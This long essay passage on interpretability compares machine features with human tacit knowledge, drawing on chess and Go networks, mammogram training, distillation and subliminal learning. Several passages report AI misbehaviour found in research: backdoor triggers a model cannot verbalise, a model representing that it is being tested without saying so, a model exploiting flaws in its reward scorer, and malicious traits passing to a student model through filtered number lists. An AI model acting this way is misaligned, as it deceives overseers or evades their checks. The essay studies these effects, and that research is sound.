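3. The other copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description. It stops at the layer the activation came from and produces a guess at the original numbers.
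4. The squared distance between the guess and the original is the error.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never processed an activation in place of a word, so the researchers began with a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 many snippets of text and asked what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's answers from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from Claude's answers.

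After that, the verbalizer learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions of the same activation and gets a higher reward for those that let the reconstructor recreate the activation more closely. The reconstructor keeps learning from the same descriptions. The reward doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. The warm start and a penalty for drifting from its style keep the text in English. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved.

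Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the share of variance explained:

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{average squared distance of activations from their mean}}$$

If the error is 0.3 of the total variance, the share explained is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start alone usually gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8. Because the errors are squared, a reconstruction at 0.7 still typically misses by $\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 55 percent, of the typical distance between an activation and the average.

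### What the missing share could be

The missing 20 to 40 percent may overstate how much of the model's state can't be put into words. Some of the missing part may be noise that makes no difference to what the model does. Some may be detail too minor to mention, and a verbalizer with 500 tokens has to leave things out.

Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the score by about the same amount, so longer training might have raised it further. The description may also contain information that the reconstructor fails to use.

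Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable", though they call the concern speculative. Their example is a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, where the model may be unable to say what the trigger is even though other methods can detect it. This would make the trigger unreportable, like the ball catchers' cue, but whoever planted it could still describe it easily.

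The score can't distinguish between these explanations, because it counts every kind of error alike. It also measures the size of each part of the activation rather than its effect on the output, so a reconstruction could score 0.99 and still miss a state that can't be put into words, takes up little of the variance, and decides the output. Researchers could learn more by subtracting the reconstruction from the activation, checking whether the model's output depends on what is left, and then trying to describe it.

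### Identifying a state without describing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue that a text can identify an activation without explaining what it does. They imagine a description whose first half lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry", and whose second half gives its supposed purpose, breaking bad news gently. If the first half is enough to rebuild the activation, the description would score just as high even if the second half were false. They compare this to a witness who describes a suspect well enough for a line-up but knows nothing about what the suspect did.

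Anthropic's results support part of this objection. The verbalizer often makes false claims about the text the model was reading, and longer training did not reduce them. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Its claims were more reliable about the general theme than about details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once.

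Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from the descriptions usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Deleting a false claim on a related subject also hurt it more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score rewards closeness to the subject rather than truth, and that true claims do well because they tend to be closest. All the deleted claims were about the text, so anyone can check them much more easily than claims about what the model is thinking.

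Researchers outside Anthropic then tested how accurate the descriptions must be to score well. They trained natural language autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They told Claude to write false statements for the warm start of one autoencoder.

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Share explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Share explained after all training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
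| Claims true of the text after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text after all training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended with almost the same score, although one of them produced almost no true statements. One likely reason is that Claude usually quoted the last words of the snippet correctly even when told to lie, and those words give the reconstructor a lot of information. An autoencoder whose warm start used only the last paragraph of each of Claude's answers still reached 0.67.

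In another of their experiments, every answer in the warm start included a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Training removed the sentence completely within 100 steps. The reward discourages words that carry no information about the activation, but it does not discourage false statements that carry such information.

These experiments used an old, small model and little data. In the descriptions from Anthropic's autoencoder for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, about 64 percent of the claims about themes and 24 percent of the claims about details were correct. Its score was lower, at 0.61, so a higher score doesn't mean a more truthful description.

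### Editing the description and watching the model

Anthropic's researchers have stronger evidence than the score, because they also used the descriptions to change what the model did. Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the verbalizer's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description and edited related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's real activation. When they scaled the difference up enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and about half the time it switched to a rhyme on "mouse" or "house".

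This edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, so another test used an edit that didn't name the answer. A user asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt.

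Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state influences the model's choice. They doubt that this shows the state is a belief about rewards, because a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers would respond to the edit in the same way. They also point out that the evidence came from intervening in the model, not from the reconstruction score.

The same doubt applies to Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 can represent being tested without saying so. Descriptions of the model's internal states mention a test more often during evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when researchers make the evaluations more realistic. The internal states therefore do differ between the two settings, but the difference could reflect how artificial a prompt looks rather than a suspicion of being tested.

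Interventions can support a more specific label. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for Texas that became active while Claude 3.5 Haiku was working out the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Šekrst and Geld want researchers to check natural language descriptions in a similar way. If changing a clause doesn't affect the reconstruction, the clause should count as unverified. If it does, researchers can apply the change to the model and see whether it behaves as they would expect from the clause.

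Some descriptions of a model's internal states have led to discoveries that researchers could confirm by other means. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of the model's states repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the reply began, as if the model thought the user's first language was Russian. Researchers then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. They did not have to guess in advance which state to look for. A state can therefore go undescribed because researchers lack a good tool, even when ordinary words fit it well.

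### Bad features, bad explainers and missing words

If a feature has no good label, the feature may be a poor one, the explainer may have missed the pattern, or people may lack a word for that pattern. Only the last possibility would support using tacit expert knowledge as a precedent.

Ronge and colleagues found clear cases of a wrong label in Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. An automated explainer had labelled one feature "references to coffee", but the feature was also active on "coffin" because it responded to the letters "coff". When the researchers turned it down strongly and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature had a label about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, but it responded just as readily to a photographer's exposure settings. Ronge and colleagues leave open whether the feature, the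 label or the attempt to steer with it was at fault. Still, both features could have been described better in words, as "the letters coff" and "the word exposure".

People miss patterns too. In Kim and colleagues' study, one researcher first thought "missing" was a bad label for a feature, because few of the feature's examples seemed to match it. A closer look showed that the examples expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted".

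That study sorted failures into three kinds of bad label or feature besides the well-explained ones:

- The explainer missed a pattern, either in the spelling or in the topic and tone. This covered 5 to 9 percent of all features.
- Two features split one concept arbitrarily. For example, one was active on words beginning with "sta" except "state", which had a feature of its own. This covered less than half a percent.
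- The feature was active on mixed examples with no coherent pattern. This accounted for nearly all the rest of the failures.

No category covered patterns that people have no word for. A researcher who looked at examples of such a feature would see no coherent pattern and would presumably put it in the last group. Some of the many seemingly incoherent features may therefore have real but unfamiliar patterns, but the size of the group can't be used to estimate how many. Kim and colleagues also suggest that features best understood by their effect on the output may deserve their own category.

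A sparse autoencoder sometimes has no feature for a concept. Anthropic tested its natural language autoencoder on a model that had learned to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had features for particular habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that the scoring system had flaws. The natural language autoencoder often described this idea directly. Someone who relied only on the features might have thought that the model's motive resisted description.

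To show that a word is missing, researchers would need to find a feature that reappears when they retrain the autoencoder and that matters to the model's performance. People would also need to be able to learn the pattern from examples but still fail to describe it. Researchers can't establish any of these conditions from a low label score.

### What chess networks contain

Chess is a good test because players have a rich vocabulary and some networks play better than any person. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for six human concepts in the Google DeepMind network that plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. The concepts included knight outposts, which are well-protected squares deep in the opponent's position, and control of the centre.

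For each concept, they looked for a direction $v$ in the activations that separates positions with the concept from positions without it:

$$v \cdot r_{\text{with}} > v \cdot r_{\text{without}}$$

Here $r$ is the network's activation for a position. In layers 2 to 5 of the network's 18, this method had an accuracy of up to 85 percent. By layer 15, accuracy had usually fallen to between 50 and 65 percent. The training examples came in pairs, one with the concept and one without, so guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers, which make the network strong, drift towards "alien representations".

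The result is real, but it doesn't justify the word "alien". The early layers are close to the raw board, and anyone can see from the board whether a knight is on an outpost. Deeper layers compute a move, and the network may drop information once it has used it. The method also read only the activation the network uses to score its chosen move. A more complicated method that read all the activations in a layer showed the same decline, but it was less accurate throughout. Above all, failing to find six human concepts doesn't show what is there instead, which could be as easy to put into words as "this move wins a piece".

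The decline may not be general either. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that AlphaZero represents the "bishop pair", the advantage of having both bishops, most clearly in its middle to late layers, according to a summary in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026).

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for a procedure instead of a concept. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, they asked whether the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, running without the engine's search program, considers its own next move before choosing the current one. In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate. A player who saw only the first move would think White had thrown away a knight.

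Leela's network keeps a separate activation for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues replaced these one at a time with activations from a slightly altered position. In layer 10, replacing the activation for the square where the later move would land (the rook's square in this puzzle) did far more damage than replacing almost any other. The average effect was equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50 to 13 percent. Among the 61 other squares they compared, the most damaging replacement would have cut it to only about 37 percent.

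They also found a component that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Blocking the connection between these two squares, a single number out of about 1.5 million of its kind, seriously worsened Leela's play in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier could also read the later move from Leela's activations with 92 percent accuracy. Leela may not look ahead in every position, since the researchers chose hard puzzles that it had solved. But in these puzzles it does something that chess players would recognise and can easily describe.

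Later work found describable processes in the deep layers too. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped at each layer. In one puzzle, the early layers favored captures, the middle ones favored checks, and only the last found the winning sacrifice. In 8,648 other puzzles, a middle layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The network's look-ahead still worked normally in these puzzles, but the late layers increasingly favored safe moves. When the researchers steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles.

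Two studies decomposed Leela and another chess network using methods similar to a sparse autoencoder. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found tactical considerations in Leela that they could check. *Chessformer* (2026) reports features for tactics such as forks, where one piece attacks two others at once. Some features made no sense when researchers saw only the positions that activated them, but became clear when they also saw which square was responsible. Without knowing the square, researchers could easily mistake such a feature for noise or for something beyond human concepts.

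Lomasov's network differs from Leela in design, so one result doesn't refute the other. The successes are also biased toward reasoning that people already understand. Jenner and colleagues chose chess partly because people know how to build chess engines and therefore know what reasoning to look for, but a search guided by that knowledge will not find unfamiliar ideas. Chess research shows that a good deal of a network's expert-level play can be described, but it doesn't show how much remains undescribed.

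### A missing word or a missing description

The component that carries information from a later move's square to an earlier one has no name in English, but it can be described in a sentence. Much of the talk about machine concepts beyond human language treats concepts that have no name as if they couldn't be described.

Hewitt and colleagues distinguish lacking a word for a concept from being unable to describe it. They want new words, but concede that a long description in ordinary language may exist for any concept. Someone without the word "house" could describe one every time it came up, but conversation would be slow, and it would be hard to form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse". The Dutch *gezelligheid* has no exact English equivalent, yet a few words about warmth, cosiness and company give an English speaker a fair idea of it.

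A new word can also stop people from assuming that a familiar label accurately describes a model's internal state. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new name, because the concept probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

A correct description of an internal state might be too long to help anyone, so their concession doesn't prove that every state has a usable one. But length depends partly on vocabulary. Describing a chess position square by square takes a long time, but a player who knows words like "fork" and "outpost" can convey what matters in a sentence. If researchers name the parts that keep recurring inside a model, some descriptions that are now too long may become short enough to use.

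## Passing on a skill without describing it

Apprentices learned trades long before anyone wrote manuals for them, so people can pass on skills they have not described. The last step of the argument from precedent is that people and machines can pass on whatever competence lies behind a model's unlabelled features in the same way. Researchers have observed undescribed skills passing from person to person, from a machine to people and from one machine to another. The transfer often works, but only if the learner already has something in common with the teacher.

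### A laser and a sapphire

In the late 1960s, physicists in many countries tried to make gas lasers more powerful by running them at higher pressure. These lasers need an even electrical discharge, but in dense gas electricity tends to jump across in a single spark. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a solution called the TEA laser, which used electrical pulses too short for a spark to form.

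Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed the TEA laser's spread to other laboratories. The laser suited his study because it either worked or did not, so anyone could tell whether a group had succeeded. Someone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. Yet no group he studied succeeded using written sources alone, or by asking a go-between who had never built one. Some groups failed even with help from people who had built one.

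In a 2021 *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins gives an example of what a circuit diagram leaves out. The diagram shows a large capacitor, which stores electric charge, connected to the laser's top electrode. People working from the diagram alone would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench and run a lead up to the electrode. The lead would be too long for the laser to work, because a long wire resists sudden changes in current. People who had visited a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

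Visitors could copy the frame without knowing why it mattered, but this part of the skill was not hard to describe. A note saying "keep this lead short" would have fitted on the diagram.

Measuring the quality of sapphire took much longer to learn. Physicists planning gravitational wave detectors wanted mirrors made from a material that keeps ringing for a long time once something sets it vibrating. They express this as a quality factor, $Q$. If a crystal vibrates $f$ times a second, and its vibrations shrink to 37 percent of their original size in a time $\tau$, then

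$$Q = \pi f \tau$$

For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University had reported quality factors of up to 400 million for sapphire, while nobody elsewhere had got above about 50 million. At 400 million, the vibration of a small crystal that vibrates 40,000 times a second takes about 53 minutes to fall to 37% of its starting amplitude. At 50 million, it takes just under 7 minutes. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian results.

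*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how a group at Glasgow University confirmed that sapphire could have a quality factor (Q) above 100 million. The group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Chekhov then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high value. Chekhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging it without getting much above 20 million. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. They still trusted him, and when he returned for a week in June 1999 with a different piece, they measured more than 100 million together. A member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

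During the measurement, the sapphire crystal hangs in a loop of thread, and any energy that leaks into the thread or its clamp makes the crystal look worse than it is. By watching Chekhov, the group learned to use a very short thread, which is less likely to vibrate in tune with the crystal, and to halve the two and a half hours they had spent pumping out air before each trial run. Above all, they learned patience. They had been inclined to accept a value that kept coming up over a morning, but Chekhov would make tiny changes for days before he believed it.

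Collins was able to write all of this down. He lists five kinds of knowledge that a visit can pass on, from trade secrets to abilities people may never be able to explain, such as speaking grammatically. He thinks the visits between Moscow and Glasgow passed on none of the last kind, because the two groups already shared a broad scientific background. Most of what the Glasgow group learned about thread length and air pressure was what he later called relational knowledge. Other details were harder to put into words, such as the knack of hanging crystals from silk thread greased with pig fat, as the Russians sometimes did.

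Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014), an editorial that recalls the dispute, calls the significance of knowledge passed on by direct contact "moot". The sapphire case can't settle the matter, because nobody tested how far another group could get with a written guide containing the same details. The visits also gave the Glasgow group a reason to keep trying. A physicist similarly told Collins that the helium-neon laser takes so much patience to start that nobody would believe it could work without knowing that one had worked before.

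### Learning from the right answers

The physicists in these studies could watch their teachers and ask them questions. With category feedback, learners find out only the right answer in each case, not which properties to look at. People usually train neural networks to classify images in the same way.

Hegdé (2020), in *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*, used this method to train people with no medical background. Fourteen of them looked at mammograms for as long as they liked and said whether each one showed cancer. They heard a sound only when they were right. Half the images showed cancer, and the rest showed harmless abnormalities that had led radiologists to call the woman back.

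Training continued until a person reached a $d'$ of 1.35 in three consecutive blocks of 48 images. An unbiased person with this score would recognise 75 percent of the cancers and wrongly flag 25 percent of the harmless images. The 14 people who finished needed an average of about 1,190 images, with a range of 576 to 1,872. Another three gave up during training, so the method may not work for everyone.

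Nobody had shown these learners where the tumours were. Before training, they looked at whatever stood out in the image. Afterwards, their eyes tended to rest on the tumour just before they answered. Horsey thought the hard part of chick sexing was knowing where to look, and that someone had to direct the learner's attention. These learners found out where to look from the right answers alone, though Hegdé had deliberately chosen cancers that are fairly easy to see.

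Pointing still seems to reduce the practice people need. A second group of 11 people saw the abnormal area outlined after each answer, and they needed about 40 percent fewer images than the first group to reach the same standard. Hegdé did not assign people to the two groups at random, so part of the gap may come from differences in the people or the equipment.

Researchers at the University of York then tried category feedback on the faint signal that radiologists can detect in breasts with no visible tumour. They gave 15 novices nine online training sessions of 720 mammograms each. Some showed the healthy breast of a woman who had cancer in the other, and some were taken one to six years before a tumour became visible. Before and after training, the researchers tested the novices on 200 other mammograms, shown for half a second each.

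Across all 15 people, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. But nine of them got better over the course of the training sessions, and these nine also improved on the tests:

| When the nine learners took the test | Average $d'$ | Equivalent share correct, for someone with no bias |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.22 | 54% |
| Straight after training | 0.43 | 59% |
| Seven to ten days later | 0.29 | 56% |

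They improved about as much on images without a visible tumour as on images with one. Picking out the successful learners afterwards is risky because some people will seem to improve by luck. To check this, the researchers simulated people who answered at random and picked out "learners" the same way. The simulated learners did no better on the second test than on the first.

The nine learners had lost most of their improvement by the last test. The researchers take this as a sign that the learners had not found a rule, since people tend to remember rules. That is plausible, but a skill this weak might have faded anyway. Radiologists' first impressions also seem to depend on recent practice.

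The York researchers ran a 2019 neural network on the same test images. On those without a visible tumour, the basic version had an AUC of 0.505, no better than guessing. Their conclusion that current networks do not easily pick up this kind of signal is now out of date. The 2019 network had learned to find cancers that were already there. In 2024 Jonas Gjesvik and colleagues tested a newer commercial program on scans from more than 116,000 Norwegian women. Four to six years before diagnosis, it gave breasts in which cancer was later found a higher average score than other breasts. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a program that estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from an ordinary mammogram.

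Category feedback works only if the learner can perceive the difference. In 2015 Richard Levenson and colleagues trained pigeons on medical images by rewarding correct answers with food. The birds learned to recognise the specks of calcium that can accompany breast cancer, but they never learned to tell harmless lumps from suspicious ones in new images. A human teacher can usually count on a pupil's eyes and brain working much like their own, but that similarity is far less certain when a machine teaches a person.

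### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so it may use ideas that no chess player has a word for. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to find such ideas and teach them without putting them into words.

They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves. For each position, the researchers compared its activations along the continuation it preferred with its activations along worse ones. They then looked for a direction $v$ that separates the two:

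$$\text{minimise } \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{so that} \quad v \cdot z^{+}_{t} > v \cdot z^{-}_{t} \ \text{ at every step } t$$

Here $z^{+}_{t}$ is the activation $t$ steps into the preferred continuation, and $z^{-}_{t}$ is the activation at the same step of a worse one. $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in $v$. Keeping it small makes most of those numbers zero, for the same reason as in a sparse autoencoder. Each direction found is a candidate concept. Its examples are other positions where the same direction separates AlphaZero's preferred continuation from a worse one.

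Most candidates were useless, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the finished program in a concept's example positions. They trained it to match the finished program's move probabilities on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. A concept passed only if its examples taught the early version more than random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
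- **Novelty.** They took the main directions in AlphaZero's activations for its own games, and the main directions in its activations for grandmasters' games. A concept passed if the first set could reconstruct it more accurately than the second. This removed 27.1 percent of the rest.

About 17 in every 1,000 candidates passed both filters. A concept that passes the novelty filter fits AlphaZero's representations of its own games better than its representations of grandmasters' games, but a grandmaster may still have had the idea.

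The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former world champions or players close to that level. Each of them studied three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles for each concept, then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried four new ones. They never saw a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The results are anonymous:

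| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 25 percent correct to 47 percent. The fourth player's published gain of 6 percentage points would fit a score of 7 out of 16, but not 7 out of 15. Of the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error of 0.12, but this mix of gains and losses implies at least 0.32. Even with the larger figure, the improvement is unlikely to be pure chance.

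The cause of the improvement is harder to establish because the study had only four players and no control group. Another four grandmasters who spent the same time on AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions might have improved just as much by learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players this experienced already look for unusual ideas. They did make such a comparison for the early version of AlphaZero, so the evidence that the concepts can be taught is better for the network than for people.

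The researchers could explain individual examples very well. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the squares around the black king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness mattered because in one continuation White gives up the queen for two lesser pieces, which leaves White better off if the pawn has moved but lost if it hasn't.

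It was hard to say what the examples had in common. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces, but that description would fit many chess games. They admit that it isn't clear what makes the examples a single concept for AlphaZero. Still, the grandmaster who studied it went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two. The concept may therefore be teachable without a precise description, though two puzzles are weak evidence.

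Another concept involved valuing space and active pieces above material. In the study's preprint, one player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a new position afterwards. Schut and colleagues also noted that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one, perhaps because they trusted familiar principles more. The scores may therefore understate how much the players understood.

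This would not work with a beginner. The lesson consisted of sequences of moves without explanation, and the grandmasters could learn from them only because they could already see what each move threatened or prevented.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Go offers evidence on a much larger scale. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. They used a modern Go program to judge each move. Play had hardly improved for decades, but it improved markedly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also began to make more moves that nobody had made before in the same position, and these new moves became better.

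Nobody had given these players a written theory of how AlphaGo played. At first they had only its games to study. From late 2017 they could also use free programs of similar design, such as Leela Zero, which showed a rating for each possible move and a predicted continuation of the game. A player could try an idea, see the rating fall and look for the reason.

This evidence is historical, not experimental, so other changes may have contributed. Shin and colleagues also judged the moves with an AI program, so a player who had only memorised AI openings would score well. But memorising would not easily explain why the players' new moves improved.

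The players were eventually able to put some of what they learned into words. For example, professionals used to think it was a mistake to invade an opponent's corner very early in the game, because the opponent gets a strong wall facing the centre in return. AI programs did it constantly. Professionals studied the programs' moves and worked out their own explanation, which was that the wall was worth less than they had thought, especially if the invader left out some customary moves that strengthen it.

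### Copying one network into another

Neural networks can pass on a skill far more directly through distillation, in which a "student" network is trained to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who named the method in 2015, pointed out that the probabilities a teacher assigns to wrong answers contain useful information, such as whether a particular image of a 2 looks more like a 3 or a 7.

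A network that recognises digits gives each possible answer a score $z_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number $T$, called the temperature, is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Suppose that the teacher looks at a handwritten 2 and gives "2" a score of 10, "3" a score of 6 and "7" a score of 3. Ignoring the other digits, the student could learn from any of these targets:

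| Target | "2" | "3" | "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher's output at $T = 1$ | 98.1% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Teacher's output at $T = 4$ | 65% | 24% | 11% |

The last row is a soft target. Another handwritten 2 that looks more like a 7 might get 65, 11 and 24 percent. An ordinary label treats the two pictures identically, but soft targets don't. If $p$ is the teacher's output and $q$ is the student's, the student's penalty is

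$$\sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

If the student gives 65, 11 and 24 percent for the first picture, the penalty is $0.24 \ln(0.24/0.11) + 0.11 \ln(0.11/0.24)$, or about 0.10. Training with the label "2" would have given this answer the same penalty as the teacher's.

Hinton and his colleagues tested distillation on 10,000 handwritten digits. A large network made 67 mistakes, and a smaller one that had learned from ordinary labels made 146. When the smaller network also learned from the large network's soft targets, it made 74.

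The researchers then removed every 3 from the examples used to teach the student. At first the student answered "3" too rarely, but after they adjusted a single number to correct this, it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like without being shown one in training, from the probability the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

This method passes on a skill without describing it. The student needs only the same kind of input and the same set of possible answers as the teacher, not the teacher's design or internal numbers. The early version of AlphaZero also learned from the finished program this way. The method requires no labels for the teacher's features and produces none for the student's.

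### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

AI developers often distil one language model, the teacher, into another, the student, by training the student on text the teacher writes. The student can pick up more than the text seems to contain. In July 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning. They told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything besides the list, then trained another copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. Asked for its favourite animal, this copy chose the owl more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent before training. Training on numbers from a model that had not been told about owls did not have this effect.

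Harmful traits can spread in the same way. The researchers used a teacher that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its lists. A student trained on the rest still gave harmful answers to about 10 percent of ordinary open-ended questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Untrained copies, and copies trained on numbers from normal teachers, almost never did.

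The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student were different models, though it did occur between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started training from the same initial parameter values. A model had to train on the lists to acquire the trait, and reading them in a prompt was not enough.

A toy model shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$. Its output on number lists depends on $a + b$, and its preference for owls depends only on $b$. Raising the teacher's $b$ by 1 strengthens its preference for owls and also raises its output on number lists by 1. The student starts with the teacher's original $a$ and $b$ and trains only on number lists. Changing $a$ and changing $b$ affect that output equally, so training closes the gap with the teacher by raising each of them by 0.5. The increase in $b$ also strengthens the student's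 preference for owls.

In a student with a different starting point, a liking for owls might depend on a third number that has nothing to do with number lists, in which case training would not change it.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let $\Delta_T$ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs on the training data respond to small changes in the model. If the student starts where the teacher started, one small training step of size $\eta$ changes it by approximately

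$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The result can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the training data are about. In the toy model, $\Delta_T$ is $(0, 1)$, $J$ is $(1, 1)$ and $\eta$ is 0.5, so the student changes by $(0.5, 0.5)$. The proof covers a single small step and assumes that the student matches the teacher's outputs directly. Training on lists of numbers only approximates this, so the experiments are still needed.

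Later work has begun to locate the signal. Amir Zur and colleagues noticed in 2025 that making a model more likely to say "owl" also makes it more likely to produce certain numbers, and vice versa. Simon Schrodi and colleagues found later that year that a trait can pass on without such links. In their experiments, most of the effect came from a small share of the tokens, where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. When the student's training skipped these tokens, the trait mostly failed to pass on. Rewording the prompts that produced the data usually prevented transfer too.

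So the signal in the numbers can be described, although people who read the lists see nothing about owls in them. To find it, researchers have to compare what different teachers would have written. Someone who has only the lists may not know there is anything to look for.

### Competence without an explanation

Subliminal learning has no close human parallel. People pick up habits from their teachers without noticing, as an apprentice might pick up a useful way of holding a tool. But the apprentice can see the tool and the hand, and the habit is part of the work being taught. Two people also never start with identical brains, so they have to teach each other through things they can both perceive.

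A model that teaches people also has to do so through examples they can follow. The grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero because its ideas appeared as moves in a game they had studied for years. If a feature responds to a pattern that people cannot see, or can see but not hold in mind, showing them more examples will not help. Another network may still learn the skill easily through distillation, so successful distillation is not evidence that people could learn it too.

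Successful teaching also doesn't show that the skill is sound. Zech's pneumonia network partly relied on signs of which hospital an X-ray came from. A student that learned to match its outputs would probably learn to use the same signs. The better it matched them, the more faithfully it would repeat the network's mistakes, yet its agreement with the network would look like success. The grandmasters' scores have a milder form of this problem because they measure agreement with AlphaZero. This hardly matters in chess, since AlphaZero is much stronger than any person and anyone who doubts a move can play out the game. In medicine, researchers have to check the student's answers against what happened to the patients, preferably at a different hospital.

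Someone who learns a skill without a description of it picks up the teacher's mistakes along with its competence, because learning this way doesn't require telling them apart. A description lets people separate the two. A doctor who reads that a network relies on a hospital's mark on the X-ray can reject that part and keep the rest, while a doctor who has learned only from the network's answers may have picked up the same habit without knowing it.

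A learner can sometimes describe what the teacher could not. The Go professionals worked out why the early corner invasion was sound, and Collins wrote down much of what the Glasgow group had learned from watching Chekhov. In both cases, people learned the skill without learning why it worked, and someone had to ask that afterward.
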